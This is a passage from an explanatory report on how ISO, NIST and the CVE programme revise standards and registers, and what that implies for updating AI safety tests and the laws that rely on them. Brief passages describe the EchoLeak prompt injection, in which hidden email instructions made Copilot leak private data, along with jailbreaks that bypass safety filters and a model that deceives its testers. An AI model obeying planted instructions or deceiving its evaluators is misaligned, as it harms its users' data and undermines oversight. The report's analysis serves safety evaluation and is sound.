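| International Standard | Agreed requirements or guidance | Review within 5 years of publication or the last confirmation | First stability date within 5 years; each confirmation adds up to 12 |
| Technical Specification | A subject still under development | Review within 3 years; recommended maximum life of 6 | Same as an International Standard |
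| Publicly Available Specification | An urgent market need | Valid for 3 years, renewable once | At most 6 years, then conversion or withdrawal |
| Technical Report | Information without requirements | No fixed review date | Same as an International Standard |

The new edition came into force on 5 October 2026, but ISO (2026) told its committees in May that the rules on stability dates would apply only from 1 May 2027. Hamaoka (濱岡, 2026) explained in a presentation for the Japanese Standards Association, *ISO/IEC Directives Part1 2026年版の改訂ポイント*, that systematic reviews already under way would continue but no new ones would start after 5 October. In July, committees were still waiting for detailed guidance. For the almost seven months between October and May, neither the systematic review process nor the rules on stability dates seem to require a committee to start a new review.

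Under the 2026 rules, a committee must decide on a document's future before its stability date, so the vote and the decision no longer add to the total time. With five years of stability and 36 months of drafting, a revised standard reaches the approval stage after eight years, or nine with the single 12-month extension that ISO/IEC now allow. But if the committee confirms the standard after five years and picks the latest stability date allowed, the next scheduled decision could come in year 17 and the revised text in year 20. These are upper limits, and a committee working on AI would presumably choose much earlier dates. Still, the limits have become looser for Technical Specifications, which exist partly for subjects that are still developing.

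ISO and IEC now automatically cancel a project if it doesn't reach the enquiry stage, when all national bodies comment and vote, within 30 months, or the approval stage within 36 months. *Updated ISO/IEC Directives*, a commentary by a long-time member of the information security subcommittee, predicts that the tighter deadlines will affect how committees plan projects and what kinds of standards they produce. Committees will probably choose narrower projects that they can finish in time.

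Time spent on interlaboratory testing, in which several laboratories try the same method to see whether their results agree, doesn't count towards the 36-month deadline. This exception would suit AI evaluation well, because laboratories could discover problems like MMLU's, where three programs gave different scores for the same questions, before the method becomes a standard.

### A committee doesn't have to wait

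Committees can start a revision at any time, under both the old rules and the new ones. They can begin the next edition while the current one is still at the enquiry stage. The slow path therefore applies only to a committee that waits until the timetable forces it to act. If members notice a new danger a year after publication, they could have a revised text ready for approval within four years of the original, or sooner if they draft quickly.

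However, a revision that expands a document's scope needs a two-thirds majority of the members voting. In the invented hacking standard, a better way of scoring break-ins would probably fall within the existing scope, but adding phone fraud would not. The change that most improves coverage may therefore need the two-thirds majority. The final draft is also hard to change. Under the 2024 rules, members could reject it or leave comments for the next review, but the committee couldn't make technical changes once members had approved it.

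Smaller changes have their own procedures:

- An amendment changes part of a standard and leaves the rest closed to comments. A committee can publish two, but a third has to become a new edition.
- A correction fixes an error or ambiguity that could lead people to apply the standard incorrectly or unsafely. Committees can't use it to update information that has merely become outdated.
- A clarification answers an urgent question about how to apply the standard, within four weeks of the responsible group accepting the question. It can't add or change any requirements.

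Like three-part version labels, these categories don't show how much a change affects scores, so an AI standard that used them would still need a rule for when to retest old models.

### Quicker documents and item-by-item updates

A Publicly Available Specification is the quickest document type in the table. Its only mandatory stage is an eight-week vote, which needs a simple majority. The committee can write the text or adopt an existing document from an outside organisation. A Technical Specification also requires a drafting stage and approval by a two-thirds majority.

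This speed can reduce comparability. ISO and IEC permit competing Publicly Available Specifications on the same subject, as long as they don't conflict with an existing International Standard. Two groups could each publish a method for testing hacking ability, and developers could choose the one on which their model looked safer. An early specification is still useful for trying out a method.

For collections that need frequent changes, committees can publish a standard as a database. They typically use this format for separate items such as symbols or definitions, and people can propose changes to individual items without reopening the whole collection. The usual time limits for one change are:

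| Stage | Weeks |
|---|---|
| Preparing the request | 4 |
| Comments | 8 |
| Revising the request in response | 4 |
| Vote | 6 |
| Reporting the result | 4 |
| Publication | 2 |
| Total | 28 |

The whole process takes about six and a half months, while drafting alone can take up to 36 months in a normal revision. The database has no stability date because its owners are supposed to review it continuously. Setting up such a database still requires most of the usual stages and approval from a management board.

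A public list of AI risks could work this way, with each risk as an item. Test items are less suitable because they can easily enter training data once published. Half a year is slow even for a risk list if a model gains a new ability in one release, but it's far quicker than waiting for a new edition.

### Dated references

ISO standards often refer to other standards, either with a year or without one. "ISO/IEC 27001:2022" means the 2022 edition, while "ISO/IEC 27001" means the latest edition, including any amendments. ISO/IEC's standard wording is "For dated references, only the edition cited applies." Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives (ISO/IEC, 2021), which covers how to write standards, requires a date on any reference to a specific clause or table, since a new edition may move or remove it.

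Suppose a hospital will buy an AI system only if it passes the invented hacking standard. If the contract uses a dated reference, naming the 2026 edition, the requirement stays the same when a new edition appears in 2028. This favours comparability, but the old edition may no longer cover an important risk. An undated reference favours coverage because the requirement changes automatically with the new edition, though a system that passed in 2027 might then fail in 2028 without having changed.

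Citing a dated edition doesn't fix all of its requirements if that edition contains undated references. If the 2026 edition requires evaluators to use "the current list of practice servers", two evaluators can follow it a year apart and run different tests. To reproduce an old result, they would also need dated versions of the list and every other document the score depends on.

FIPS 140-3, NIST's security standard for products that encrypt data, takes most of its requirements from the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 19790. Because the standard cites that edition by date, the American requirements did not automatically change when ISO and IEC published a new edition in 2025. NIST has to decide whether and when to adopt the new text, which gives the agency time to assess it but can leave the requirements out of date.

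### Three years to change editions

A new edition usually comes with a transition period, so that organisations don't fall out of compliance on the day it appears. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for managing information security, and independent certification bodies check whether organisations meet them. The 2013 edition had an annex of 114 security controls. The October 2022 edition reorganised the annex into 93 controls, including 11 new ones that cover areas such as cloud services and gathering intelligence about threats.

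The International Accreditation Forum, an association of the bodies that oversee certifiers, gave organisations three years to move to the new edition. Certifiers could not issue new certificates under the old edition after April 2024, and existing certificates became invalid at the end of October 2025. Organisations could therefore hold certificates based on the 2013 controls for about twelve years, nine before the new edition and three during the transition.

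The three-year transition gave organisations time to change their procedures, retrain staff and book an audit. But during that time, "certified to ISO 27001" could mean either of two sets of requirements. *Standards Revision & Transition*, a page from the British standards body BSI, lists four other popular management standards under revision, including ISO 9001 on quality, so many organisations will soon have to go through similar transitions.

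Three years would be too long for many AI tests, which can saturate within two years of release. A developer also doesn't need to retrain thousands of employees before running a new test, though it does need time to set up the software, run the models and add safeguards if the test reveals a problem.

Accepting either version of a standard during a transition period also produces no data for linking the two unless evaluators run both on the same models, as they would in an overlap period. During the three-year ISO/IEC 27001 transition, a typical company held a certificate for the old edition and then obtained one for the new edition. It had no reason to undergo two full audits at once just so that researchers could compare the results.

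### NIST's different speeds

NIST has no single revision schedule. Three of its best-known documents show how much its practice varies:

| Document | What it contains | Main versions | How smaller changes happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary guidance on managing risks from AI | 1.0 in January 2023 | Minor versions such as 1.1, and separate companion documents |
| SP 800-53 | A catalogue of security and privacy controls | Revision 4 in April 2013, Revision 5 in September 2020 | Numbered releases such as 5.1.1 and 5.2.0 |
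| FIPS 140 | Security requirements for encryption products | 140-2 in May 2001, 140-3 in March 2019 | Separate documents that list approved methods |

The AI Risk Management Framework divides an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST published it in January 2023 and promised a formal review, with input from the AI community, by 2028. The first part of the version number changes for a major revision and the second for a minor one. In July 2024, NIST updated the coverage without changing the framework itself, by adding a separate profile that lists 12 risks of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images and other content.

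The first major push to revise the framework was political. In 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A March 2026 presentation by NIST (2026) listed this revision as a task, along with building national security evaluations of AI and updating them "as necessary". Revisions can therefore remove risks as well as add them, and for reasons other than changes in the technology. Readers could see from a version number that the text had changed, but they would have to compare the versions to find out which risks had been removed.

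SP 800-53 shows how quickly NIST can make a focused change. More than seven years passed between Revisions 4 and 5, but NIST has since published small releases. In June 2025, an executive order required NIST to update the catalogue's advice on installing software patches and updates securely. NIST took comments for two weeks and published release 5.2.0 in late August, less than three months after the order. The release added a few controls, including one on finding the root cause of a failed update, and left most of the catalogue unchanged.

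Users may be slow to adopt even a quick release. When NIST published release 5.1.1 in November 2023, it let organisations that already used Revision 5 put off the changes until release 6.0.0. The catalogue was more up to date, but an organisation could follow "Revision 5" for years without the new controls. Allowing the delay limited disruption, but it made "Revision 5" a less precise description of the controls an organisation used.

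FIPS 140 changes much more slowly, because a laboratory has to test each encryption product and a government programme has to validate it. Almost 18 years passed between 140-2 and 140-3. Laboratories began testing against the new version in September 2020, and for about a year companies could generally submit new products under either. NIST planned to keep the remaining 140-2 certificates active until September 2026, seven and a half years after it approved 140-3. NIST keeps the lists of approved encryption methods in separate documents, so it can add or remove a method without rewriting the whole standard.

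### Zero drafts

NIST has also tried to shorten the early part of the ISO process for AI. In March 2025, it announced a pilot project to write "zero drafts", which are proposals for standards that are as complete as possible before a committee begins work. It chose two topics: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation of AI systems. For testing and evaluation, NIST published a detailed outline and asked for comments before writing a draft.

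The documentation project is further along. NIST published an initial draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), in July, 16 months after the project began, and invited comments until mid-September. Once NIST has a final version, it will submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's joint subcommittee on AI. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and the international subcommittee accepts it, the usual procedure begins. NIST expects to be one of many contributors from then on, and does not plan to maintain its own version.

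A zero draft can save time because ISO committees normally start with an outline or a rough working draft. But the proposal still needs a vote, which takes 12 weeks by default or eight if the chair shortens it, and the project can then take up to 36 months to reach the approval stage. If the subcommittee accepted the documentation proposal at the start of 2027, the deadline would be the start of 2030, nearly five years after NIST announced the pilot. A good first draft makes an earlier finish more likely, but many countries would still have to agree.

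The project also favours subjects that researchers already understand well. NIST looks for topics with a "science-backed body of work", and Amironesei and Dunietz limited their templates to datasets and models because practices for documenting whole AI systems are less mature. Their definition of a model excludes filters that check its outputs, but in *AIR-BENCH Live* the only two perfect scores came from filters on the companies' servers. So a developer could follow the template fully without documenting the filter that produced its score. The draft lets organisations extend the templates through "profiles", which might cover such filters before a future edition does.

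### NIST's newer work on AI testing

Much of NIST's recent work is advice on how to build a test. In August, NIST opened a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) for comment (TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"). ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) explains that organisations follow a four-stage method to design assessments for their own purposes instead of relying on a single test for everyone. The method could remain useful while the tests change, but two organisations that follow it correctly may produce scores that can't be compared.

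NIST's November 2026 draft on uplift studies is also about method. Its advice to randomly assign people to work with or without an AI model applies whichever model is the latest, but the tasks and comparison tools depend on current technology, because an "ordinary" internet search in 2026 may already include an AI-written answer. Both it and AI 800-2, NIST's guidance on benchmark evaluations, were still drafts in early December.

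The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) is different because NIST supplies the test. NIST (2026) published version 1.0 of its road map on 24 July. Developers volunteer their models for testing in a closed environment on data they haven't seen, which should better protect the results from contamination. Every model is tested on the same data with the same metrics, so the results should also be comparable. According to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, the programme began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and will add others over time. These tasks mostly test ability rather than safety, but a safety evaluation could use the same arrangement.

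Adding tasks improves coverage without making old results useless, as long as NIST keeps the existing tasks unchanged and reports each one separately. An overall average would be less stable, because a new task can change it even when the model and the existing tasks stay the same. For example, a model that scores 80, 70 and 60 on three tasks averages 70, but adding a fourth task on which it scores 30 lowers the average to 60.

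Keeping the data secret also doesn't stop a test from becoming too easy. In its launch notice, NIST (2026) promised participants a growing number of datasets and tasks, which would help if it adds harder ones as models improve. But the programme was only a few months old in December 2026, so it's too early to know how quickly NIST will replace tasks that no longer distinguish between the leading models.

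NIST's separate programme on generative AI uses dated rounds instead. It ran a text pilot in 2024 and scheduled new text and image-watermarking rounds for October 2026, according to the programme's website. Some of its challenges test both systems that generate content and systems that try to detect it. These tests need new material because a detector that catches fakes made by 2024 models may miss those made by newer ones. Including the year in each round's name at least makes it clear when two results come from different rounds.

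### What carries over to AI safety tests

The clearest lesson from ISO and NIST is that guidance on testing methods goes out of date more slowly than the content of a test. Suppose again that models can finish two-hour tasks today and that the length of task they can finish doubles every four months. During 36 months of drafting, it would double nine times, to 1,024 hours. A committee that chose its hardest tasks at the start would probably approve a test that every leading model could pass. Even with a doubling time of seven months, the length would grow about 35-fold. But a requirement to record the prompts, tools and computing budget would be as useful after those three years as before.

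Guidance still goes out of date. The AI Risk Management Framework needed a supplement on generative AI after 18 months, and advice written for multiple-choice questions doesn't cover how to test a model that operates software for a week. A document's long life also doesn't prove that its contents are still good. ISO/IEC 27004 may go eleven years between editions partly because measurement principles are stable and partly because revising a standard takes a lot of volunteers' time.

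Protocols and graders contain both kinds of material. The rule that every model in a comparison should get the same computing budget can stay in place for years, while the right budget may change with each generation of models. A committee could put the rule in an International Standard and the budget itself in a database or a small numbered release. Secret test items need a different arrangement, because publishing them in a standard or a public database would reveal them. An organisation like NIST would have to store them, decide when to replace them, and keep the retired ones to check old results.

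## How does the CVE system take in new threats within days?

An item-by-item change to an ISO database takes about six and a half months, whereas CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), a public catalogue of security flaws in software and hardware, takes in new flaws within days. CVE dates from 1999, and the non-profit MITRE Corporation maintains it with US government sponsorship. Each flaw gets a number, such as CVE-2021-44228 for Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. Banks, software companies and scanning tools can all use that number to identify the same flaw.

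### From report to record

Suppose a researcher discovers that a video-call program lets strangers read files on a user's computer. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), the flaw gets into the catalogue as follows:

1. The researcher reports it to the numbering authority responsible for the program. This is an organisation with permission to assign CVE numbers, and often it is the company that makes the product.
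2. The authority decides whether the flaw is a vulnerability, roughly a weakness that someone can exploit to read, alter or block what they shouldn't. If it still can't tell after a reasonable effort, it should assign a number anyway.
3. It reserves a number, usually while the company works on a fix and the details are still private.
4. Once the authority has made the flaw public, it should publish the record within 24 hours and must do so within 72.

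A company can't hold up the process for long by ignoring a flaw that is already public. If it refuses to assign a number or doesn't answer within 72 hours, a supervising organisation decides whether the flaw is real. If it is, the organisation has another authority assign a number within a further 72 hours. If the other organisations follow the rules, an uncooperative company can delay the number by about six days.

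The process is fast partly because many organisations share the work and a record needs little information. It has to name at least one product that is or may be affected, give the type or cause of the flaw, describe the flaw briefly and link to a public page about it. Since August 2026, an authority that can't yet determine the type or cause can add it later. The record doesn't need a severity score, and the authority should assign a CVE number even if no fix exists.

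### Publish first, correct later

Authorities can change a record after publication, for example to add a fix. They can also split one record into several or merge duplicates. In a merge, according to MITRE's *Process to Correct Counting Issues*, they keep one number and mark the others "rejected", with a pointer to the one they kept. NVD's *Vulnerability Status* explains that a rejected number stays on the list so that anyone who finds it in an old document can learn that it is invalid. Radical Notion's *The CVE Lifecycle* adds that a rejected number is never reused.

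Few CVE records are rejected after publication. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* counted 603 rejections among 31,103 records for 2023, but 517 of those rejections came before publication. The other 86 make up about 0.3% of all the records, which suggests that quick publication rarely adds entries that don't belong on the list. The rejection rate is a weaker measure of accuracy, because a record can contain wrong details without being rejected.

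A CVE record can change a lot while its number stays the same, as happened after Log4Shell. The first fix, in December 2021, was incomplete, and the remaining flaw got its own number, CVE-2021-45046. Its severity score rose from 3.7 to 9.0 out of 10 within days, once researchers realised that attackers could do more with it than they had thought. The number still referred to the same flaw, but anyone who wanted to see the first day's record needed a saved copy.

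The CVE rules have changed about once a year recently, with new versions in May 2024, May 2025 and August 2026. The program must not apply rule changes to existing CVE numbers or published records, so a stricter definition of a vulnerability wouldn't remove old entries.

### Parts that move at different speeds

| Part | What it does | How often it changes |
|---|---|---|
| CVE list | Names flaws | Daily, with about 300 new records a day on average in 2026 |
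| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue | Lists flaws that attackers have used | As evidence of attacks comes in, about once a day on average in 2026 |
| CVE rules | Settle what gets a number | About once a year since 2024 |
| CVSS | Turns the features of a flaw into a severity score | Every four to eight years |

The second row covers the catalogue run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US agency that also sponsors CVE. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 additions to it between 1 January and 27 November 2026. Under a CISA directive from June 2026, the deadline for US federal agencies to fix a flaw depends on whether the affected system is reachable from the internet, whether the flaw is in the catalogue, whether attackers can fully automate the attack, and how much control they gain. In the worst case, the agency has three days, according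 to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026).

So a new threat can change what agencies must do this week, even if the severity formula stays the same. But the catalogue isn't a neutral measure of attacks. VulnCheck, a security company with its own list of exploited flaws, had 1,363 entries for 2026 by mid-November, about four times CISA's count. The two lists may not cover the same period or kinds of evidence, and a trend that mixed them would be meaningless.

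### Old and new severity scores, side by side

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is the part that changes slowly. An analyst answers a fixed set of questions about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and how much damage would follow, and a formula turns the answers into a score from 0 to 10. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, copies the CVE list and adds details such as these scores. According to an NVD notice, the database has included CVSS version 2 since 2007, version 3.0 since 2015 and version 3.1 since 2019. Version 4.0 came out in November 2023.

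A new version can change the label on a flaw even if the number stays the same. NVD sets out the bands for versions 2 and 3.0:

| Score | Label in version 2 | Label in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1–3.9 | Low | Low |
| 4.0–6.9 | Medium | Medium |
| 7.0–8.9 | High | High |
| 9.0–10.0 | High | Critical |

A flaw's score often changes between versions too. Log4Shell scores 9.3 in CVSS version 2, which is "high", and 10.0 in version 3.1, which is "critical". Version 2 has no "critical" rating, so a company policy of fixing every critical flaw within a week would not have applied to any flaws under that version.

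The NVD dealt with this by showing both scores, each with its version. *Retirement of CVSS v2* (NVD, 2022) explains that the database stopped producing version 2 scores only in July 2022, when CISA's policies had finished moving to newer versions. The two versions overlapped for about seven years, so users could compare how the formulas scored the same flaws, and the old scores stayed in the database. Since July 2024, the database has also displayed CISA's scores next to those from its own analysts and the numbering authorities, and NIST labels each with its source. With the version and source labels, readers can tell whether two scores differ because of the formula or because of who applied it.

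Long overlaps between scoring versions take little extra work. An analyst can score one description of a flaw with two formulas in minutes, whereas testing an AI model on two versions of a test means running it twice. Long overlaps also let people delay switching. In April 2026, two and a half years after version 4.0 appeared, NVD still said its analysts used version 3.1 for records that arrived without a score.

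Missing information can also distort these scores. When a company announced a flaw but gave no details, the NVD's policy (at least until 2024) was to assume the worst and score it 10.0. This gave companies a reason to disclose more, but a 10.0 could reflect either a severe flaw or an uninformative announcement. An AI standard that treated untested risks as failures would have the same advantage and drawback.

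### Faster than the analysts

A new CVE record usually reaches the NVD within an hour. The next step, which NIST calls enrichment, is much slower. An analyst reads the linked pages, searches for others, classifies the type of weakness, adds a severity score if there is none, and lists the affected products in a form that software can read. An experienced colleague then checks the result. Without the product list, a company's scanning tool may be unable to match the flaw to the software the company uses.

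CVE submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to NIST (2026). NIST's analysts enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but they still could not keep up with new submissions or clear the large backlog they had had since early 2024.

On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to enrich every flaw in its database. It now prioritizes flaws in CISA's catalogue, which it aims to enrich within one business day, and flaws in software that the federal government uses or that counts as critical under a 2021 executive order. Other flaws still appear in the database, but with no date for enrichment. NIST also moved its backlog of records from before March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category. It stopped routinely calculating its own severity score when the numbering authority had already supplied one, which removes an independent check. NIST acknowledged that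 its criteria might miss some high-impact flaws and invited users to request enrichment by email.

Then submissions sped up again. *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that more than 67,000 CVEs had been published by 18 September and that a forecast put the year's total at 96,000. The count passed that forecast about seven weeks before the end of the year. VulnCheck counted 100,222 on 13 November, and the tracking site CVE.ICU counted 97,664 the next morning.

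| | Records per day |
|---|---|
| New CVEs, 2025 | 132 |
| New CVEs, 1 January to 18 September 2026 | about 260 |
| New CVEs, 19 September to 14 November 2026 | about 540 |
| NIST's enrichment, 2025 | about 115 |

The two figures for 2026 are rough because they combine different counts. But at its 2025 speed, NIST could have enriched only about a fifth of the new records this autumn.

AI is probably the main cause of the increase in CVEs. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of it to people searching code with AI tools. Anthropic's bug-finding programme, Glasswing, accounts for only 442 of the year's CVEs, so the increase doesn't come from one large project. Because people were searching much harder, the increase also doesn't show that software became twice as insecure in a year. CVE counts depend on how much effort goes into looking, a weakness they share with AI test scores when elicitation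 changes.

VulnCheck found that attackers exploit about 1.4% of new flaws, a share that has stayed stable. But someone has to identify those flaws, and there is less time to do it. Among exploited flaws, the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. The people who fix software are also struggling. Since late October, the volunteers behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, have accepted private reports only for serious flaws. They handle the rest in public, where more people can help. More than 90% of the reports they had received in recent years were not serious enough to qualify.

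Fast intake has mostly moved the delay from listing flaws to analysing them. The same would happen to a public list of AI risks. Suppose a standard lists 100 risks and has a test for each. If its maintainers add 40 risks a month but can build only ten tests a month, after a year the list has 580 risks and 220 tests, and coverage has dropped from 100% to 38%. The list is still an improvement, because the risks would have existed anyway and everyone can now see the gap. But the maintainers need a rule for choosing which ten tests to build each month. It would be better to agree on one before the backlog forms than to wait until two years afterwards, as NIST did.

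### Plans for repair

In September 2026, CISA published a framework for moving the CVE Program from growth to what it calls a "quality era". It covers governance, participation, data infrastructure and the content of records. CISA suggests measures such as the share of records that meet defined criteria and how often records need correcting after publication, but sets no targets or deadlines. A low correction rate could mislead on its own, since corrections also become rarer when nobody has time to check. Russel Van Tuyl of the security company SpecterOps welcomed the framework for recognising that faster discovery has to come with better data and faster coordination.

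Older concerns about the CVE program are its funding and its dependence on a single organisation. It nearly lost its US government funding in 2025, and O'Flaherty (2026) recalls in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* that many experts criticised it as a single point of failure. A shared AI safety standard with one sponsor would have the same weakness, even with a good revision schedule.

NIST has asked more basic questions about the database. Its request for ideas, published on 12 August with a deadline of 13 October, contained 30 questions, according to *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization* (Poireault, 2026). One was whether current identifiers, product names and severity scores are sufficient when AI does much of the work, as ANSI's *Modernizing the National Vulnerability Database for the AI Era* (2026) reports. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, a response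 by Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, argued that AI-driven threats were outpacing traditional ways of managing vulnerabilities and called for four structural changes to the CVE system. Tyler Reguly of the security company Fortra thinks AI is useful for finding obscure flaws but wouldn't yet trust it to fix them in critical systems.

NIST is also automating enrichment. NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* describes V-etalon, an AI tool for adding details to records, and in September the agency held a webinar on early results from a workflow that uses AI agents. Unless NIST hires several times as many analysts, automation looks like the only way to keep up with 540 records a day. It would also shift the grading of flaws from people to a tool, so NIST should first have both enrich the same sample of records. Otherwise, a change in severity scores could be due to the new grader rather than the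 flaws, as can happen when an AI test changes graders.

### Where the comparison with AI testing breaks down

CVE can grow quickly without harming comparability because adding an entry doesn't change the existing ones. A list of AI risks could grow the same way, but adding an item to a test that combines its items into one score changes how that score is calculated. CVE is therefore quite a good model for the risk list but a much weaker one for the tests.

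The CVE system can move quickly partly because a record only has to identify a flaw. An expert who can show that a program leaks files has more or less established that the flaw exists. Whether an AI model can help someone plan a cyberattack is a matter of degree, and evaluators need tasks, a protocol, and a comparison with what people can do without the model. The 72-hour deadline would therefore be realistic for adding "models can now run a fraud across several websites" to a list of AI risks, but not for measuring how well they do it.

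Many AI dangers also have no patch. A software company can usually correct the faulty lines of code and leave the rest alone. If a model has learned enough biology to be dangerous, the developer can train it to refuse, add filters or restrict access, but the knowledge may still be there and someone may find a way round the safeguards. Developers can't easily remove a model's ability to attack networks without harming its ability to defend them. A register would still be useful, since CVE allows for flaws without a fix, but an entry might stay open for years and apply to each new model.

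A CVE record must link to a public page with information about the flaw. This helps attackers too. The security company CrowdStrike found that 88% of attacks using a public demonstration of a flaw began within 48 hours of the demonstration's release. But defenders can install the fix, and the record remains useful. A refusal test loses its value once its prompts are public, so an AI register could publish the risk, the affected models and the result, but would have to keep most of the test items secret.

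### Registers of AI flaws

CVE already covers some AI flaws. Under its rules, the organizations that assign CVE numbers can't refuse one solely because a product uses AI. In June 2025, Microsoft published CVE-2025-32711, the record for a flaw in its Copilot assistant that researchers named EchoLeak. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant send out a company's private data. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers. EchoLeak is close to an ordinary security flaw because it affected a specific product, gave attackers a way to steal data, and could be repaired.

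Much of what safety evaluators look for fits badly:

| Finding | Obstacle in the CVE rules |
|---|---|
| A prompt gets past a model's safety filter | Bypassing an "inherently imperfect" detection technique shouldn't normally count as a vulnerability |
| A model can give useful help with a biological weapon | Nobody's data or computer system is necessarily compromised |
| An unreleased model deceives its testers | Products that were never publicly available shouldn't get numbers |
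| One jailbreak works on five companies' models | Products that don't share the faulty code should get separate numbers |

These are interpretations, and numbering authorities have room for judgement. The CVE Program must also consider changing its rules if a consensus develops about an issue that merely resembles a vulnerability. But expanding CVE to cover all four cases would mean abandoning its focus on cybersecurity when it already can't keep up.

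Others have proposed separate systems. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, published by Shayne Longpre and colleagues in March 2025, called for a standard form for reporting AI flaws, company programmes that accept such reports and protect good-faith researchers from legal action, and a shared channel for passing a report to every developer it may affect. With that channel, someone who finds the jailbreak that works on five companies' models would no longer have to contact each company. The proposal covers flaws well beyond security, but a form and a channel don't settle how to measure a dangerous ability.

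The AI registers already in use are older and narrower. The AI Vulnerability Database, a volunteer project, gives AI failures permanent numbers much like CVE's. The AI Incident Database, open since 2020, collects cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Evaluators can use it to find out that a test missed something, but usually only after the event. CVE is fast because a large network of companies number flaws in their own products under common deadlines. As of 2025, neither AI database had such a network. Building one is probably harder than designing the database, because a developer gains little from publicly numbering a flaw that it can't fix.

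## What happens when laws and commitments depend on a test that changes?

When a test score triggers a duty, such as delaying a release, adding safeguards or reporting to a regulator, revising the test can create or remove that duty. Companies therefore have a financial interest in which version applies. Revisions cause less trouble for readers of a ranking, who only have to check which version a score came from.

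### A pass mark of 0.70

Suppose a regulator allows companies to sell a model only if it scores at least 0.70 on AIR-BENCH, the refusal benchmark whose makers rewrote every prompt in 2026. *AIR-BENCH Live* gives English scores for 14 models on both sets of prompts. Seven would pass on the old prompts and four on the new ones.

| Model | Old prompts | New prompts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Passes both |
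| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Passes both |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.90 | 0.91 | Passes both |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.74 | 0.72 | Passes both |
| Kimi K2 | 0.81 | 0.62 | Passes only the old |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.73 | 0.67 | Passes only the old |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.70 | 0.61 | Passes only the old |

The other seven fail both. Three models would become illegal to sell even though nobody had changed them. Llama 3 8B was a doubtful case from the start, because its unrounded score could be as low as 0.695.

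The regulator could lower the mark to allow for the harder prompts, but no mark on the new version passes the same models as 0.70 did on the old one. At 0.61, all seven of the original models pass, but so do Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, which failed before. The closest match is 0.66 or 0.67, where Kimi K2 and Llama 3 8B still fail.

The wording of the rule also affects which models pass. Claude Haiku 4.5 averages 0.89 across all four languages of the new version but scores only 0.21 on requests about automated decision-making. If the regulator required 0.70 in every group of risks instead of on average, only GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could pass, and their perfect scores came from filters on the companies' servers.

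### What current laws say about updating

No major AI law sets a pass mark on a named safety benchmark. Legislators have mostly told developers to keep their own tests and rules up to date.

| Rule | Status | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In application since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models evaluate them with methods that reflect the state of the art |
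| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, safety chapter | Voluntary, published July 2025 | Signatories reassess their safety framework at least every 12 months, and usually update the report on their most capable models every six |
| California's SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | Large developers review their safety framework at least once a year, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days |
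| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025, due to apply from January 2027 | A similar yearly review |

The phrase "state of the art" in the EU AI Act works much like an undated reference in an ISO standard, since the duty changes as the science does. But this means developers can't be sure in advance which test the European Commission would accept.

The Code of Practice calls for internal validity (the result isn't an artefact of how the evaluator ran the test), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Reproducibility is a reason to keep a test fixed, but a developer can revise the test to match the state of the art and still meet this requirement by documenting each version fully. That documentation doesn't make scores from different versions comparable. The Code's 12 months is a maximum, and signatories have to reassess their framework sooner if they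 have reason to think it is no longer adequate.

In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write technical standards for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules that depend on those standards. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the AI Act. This applies to a particular edition of the standard, so a newer edition doesn't carry the presumption until the Commission cites it. The standards mainly concern high-risk systems, so they wouldn't settle how to test whether a general-purpose model can help with cyberattacks.

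SB 53 has a different weakness, which is that companies can rewrite the thresholds that bind them. It requires large developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework, which makes their own thresholds legally binding. But a developer whose new model is about to cross a threshold could raise the threshold, release the model, and publish its reasons up to 30 days after the change. The California attorney general could penalise the developer for ignoring its framework or lying about it, but probably not for having a weaker one.

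None of the four rules requires a developer to run the old and the new test on the same model, so regulators will often learn that a test has changed but not by how much.

### Thresholds measured in computing power

The laws contain some fixed numbers, and those are already becoming outdated. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer operations than that, some far fewer, and that the models below the threshold included some that advanced the frontier.

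If California counts operations the way Anthropic does, those models don't trigger the report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model. Anthropic would still have to keep a framework if it has trained any model above the threshold. The measure hasn't changed since the law passed, but developers have learned to get more capability from each operation, so stronger models can now stay below the same threshold.

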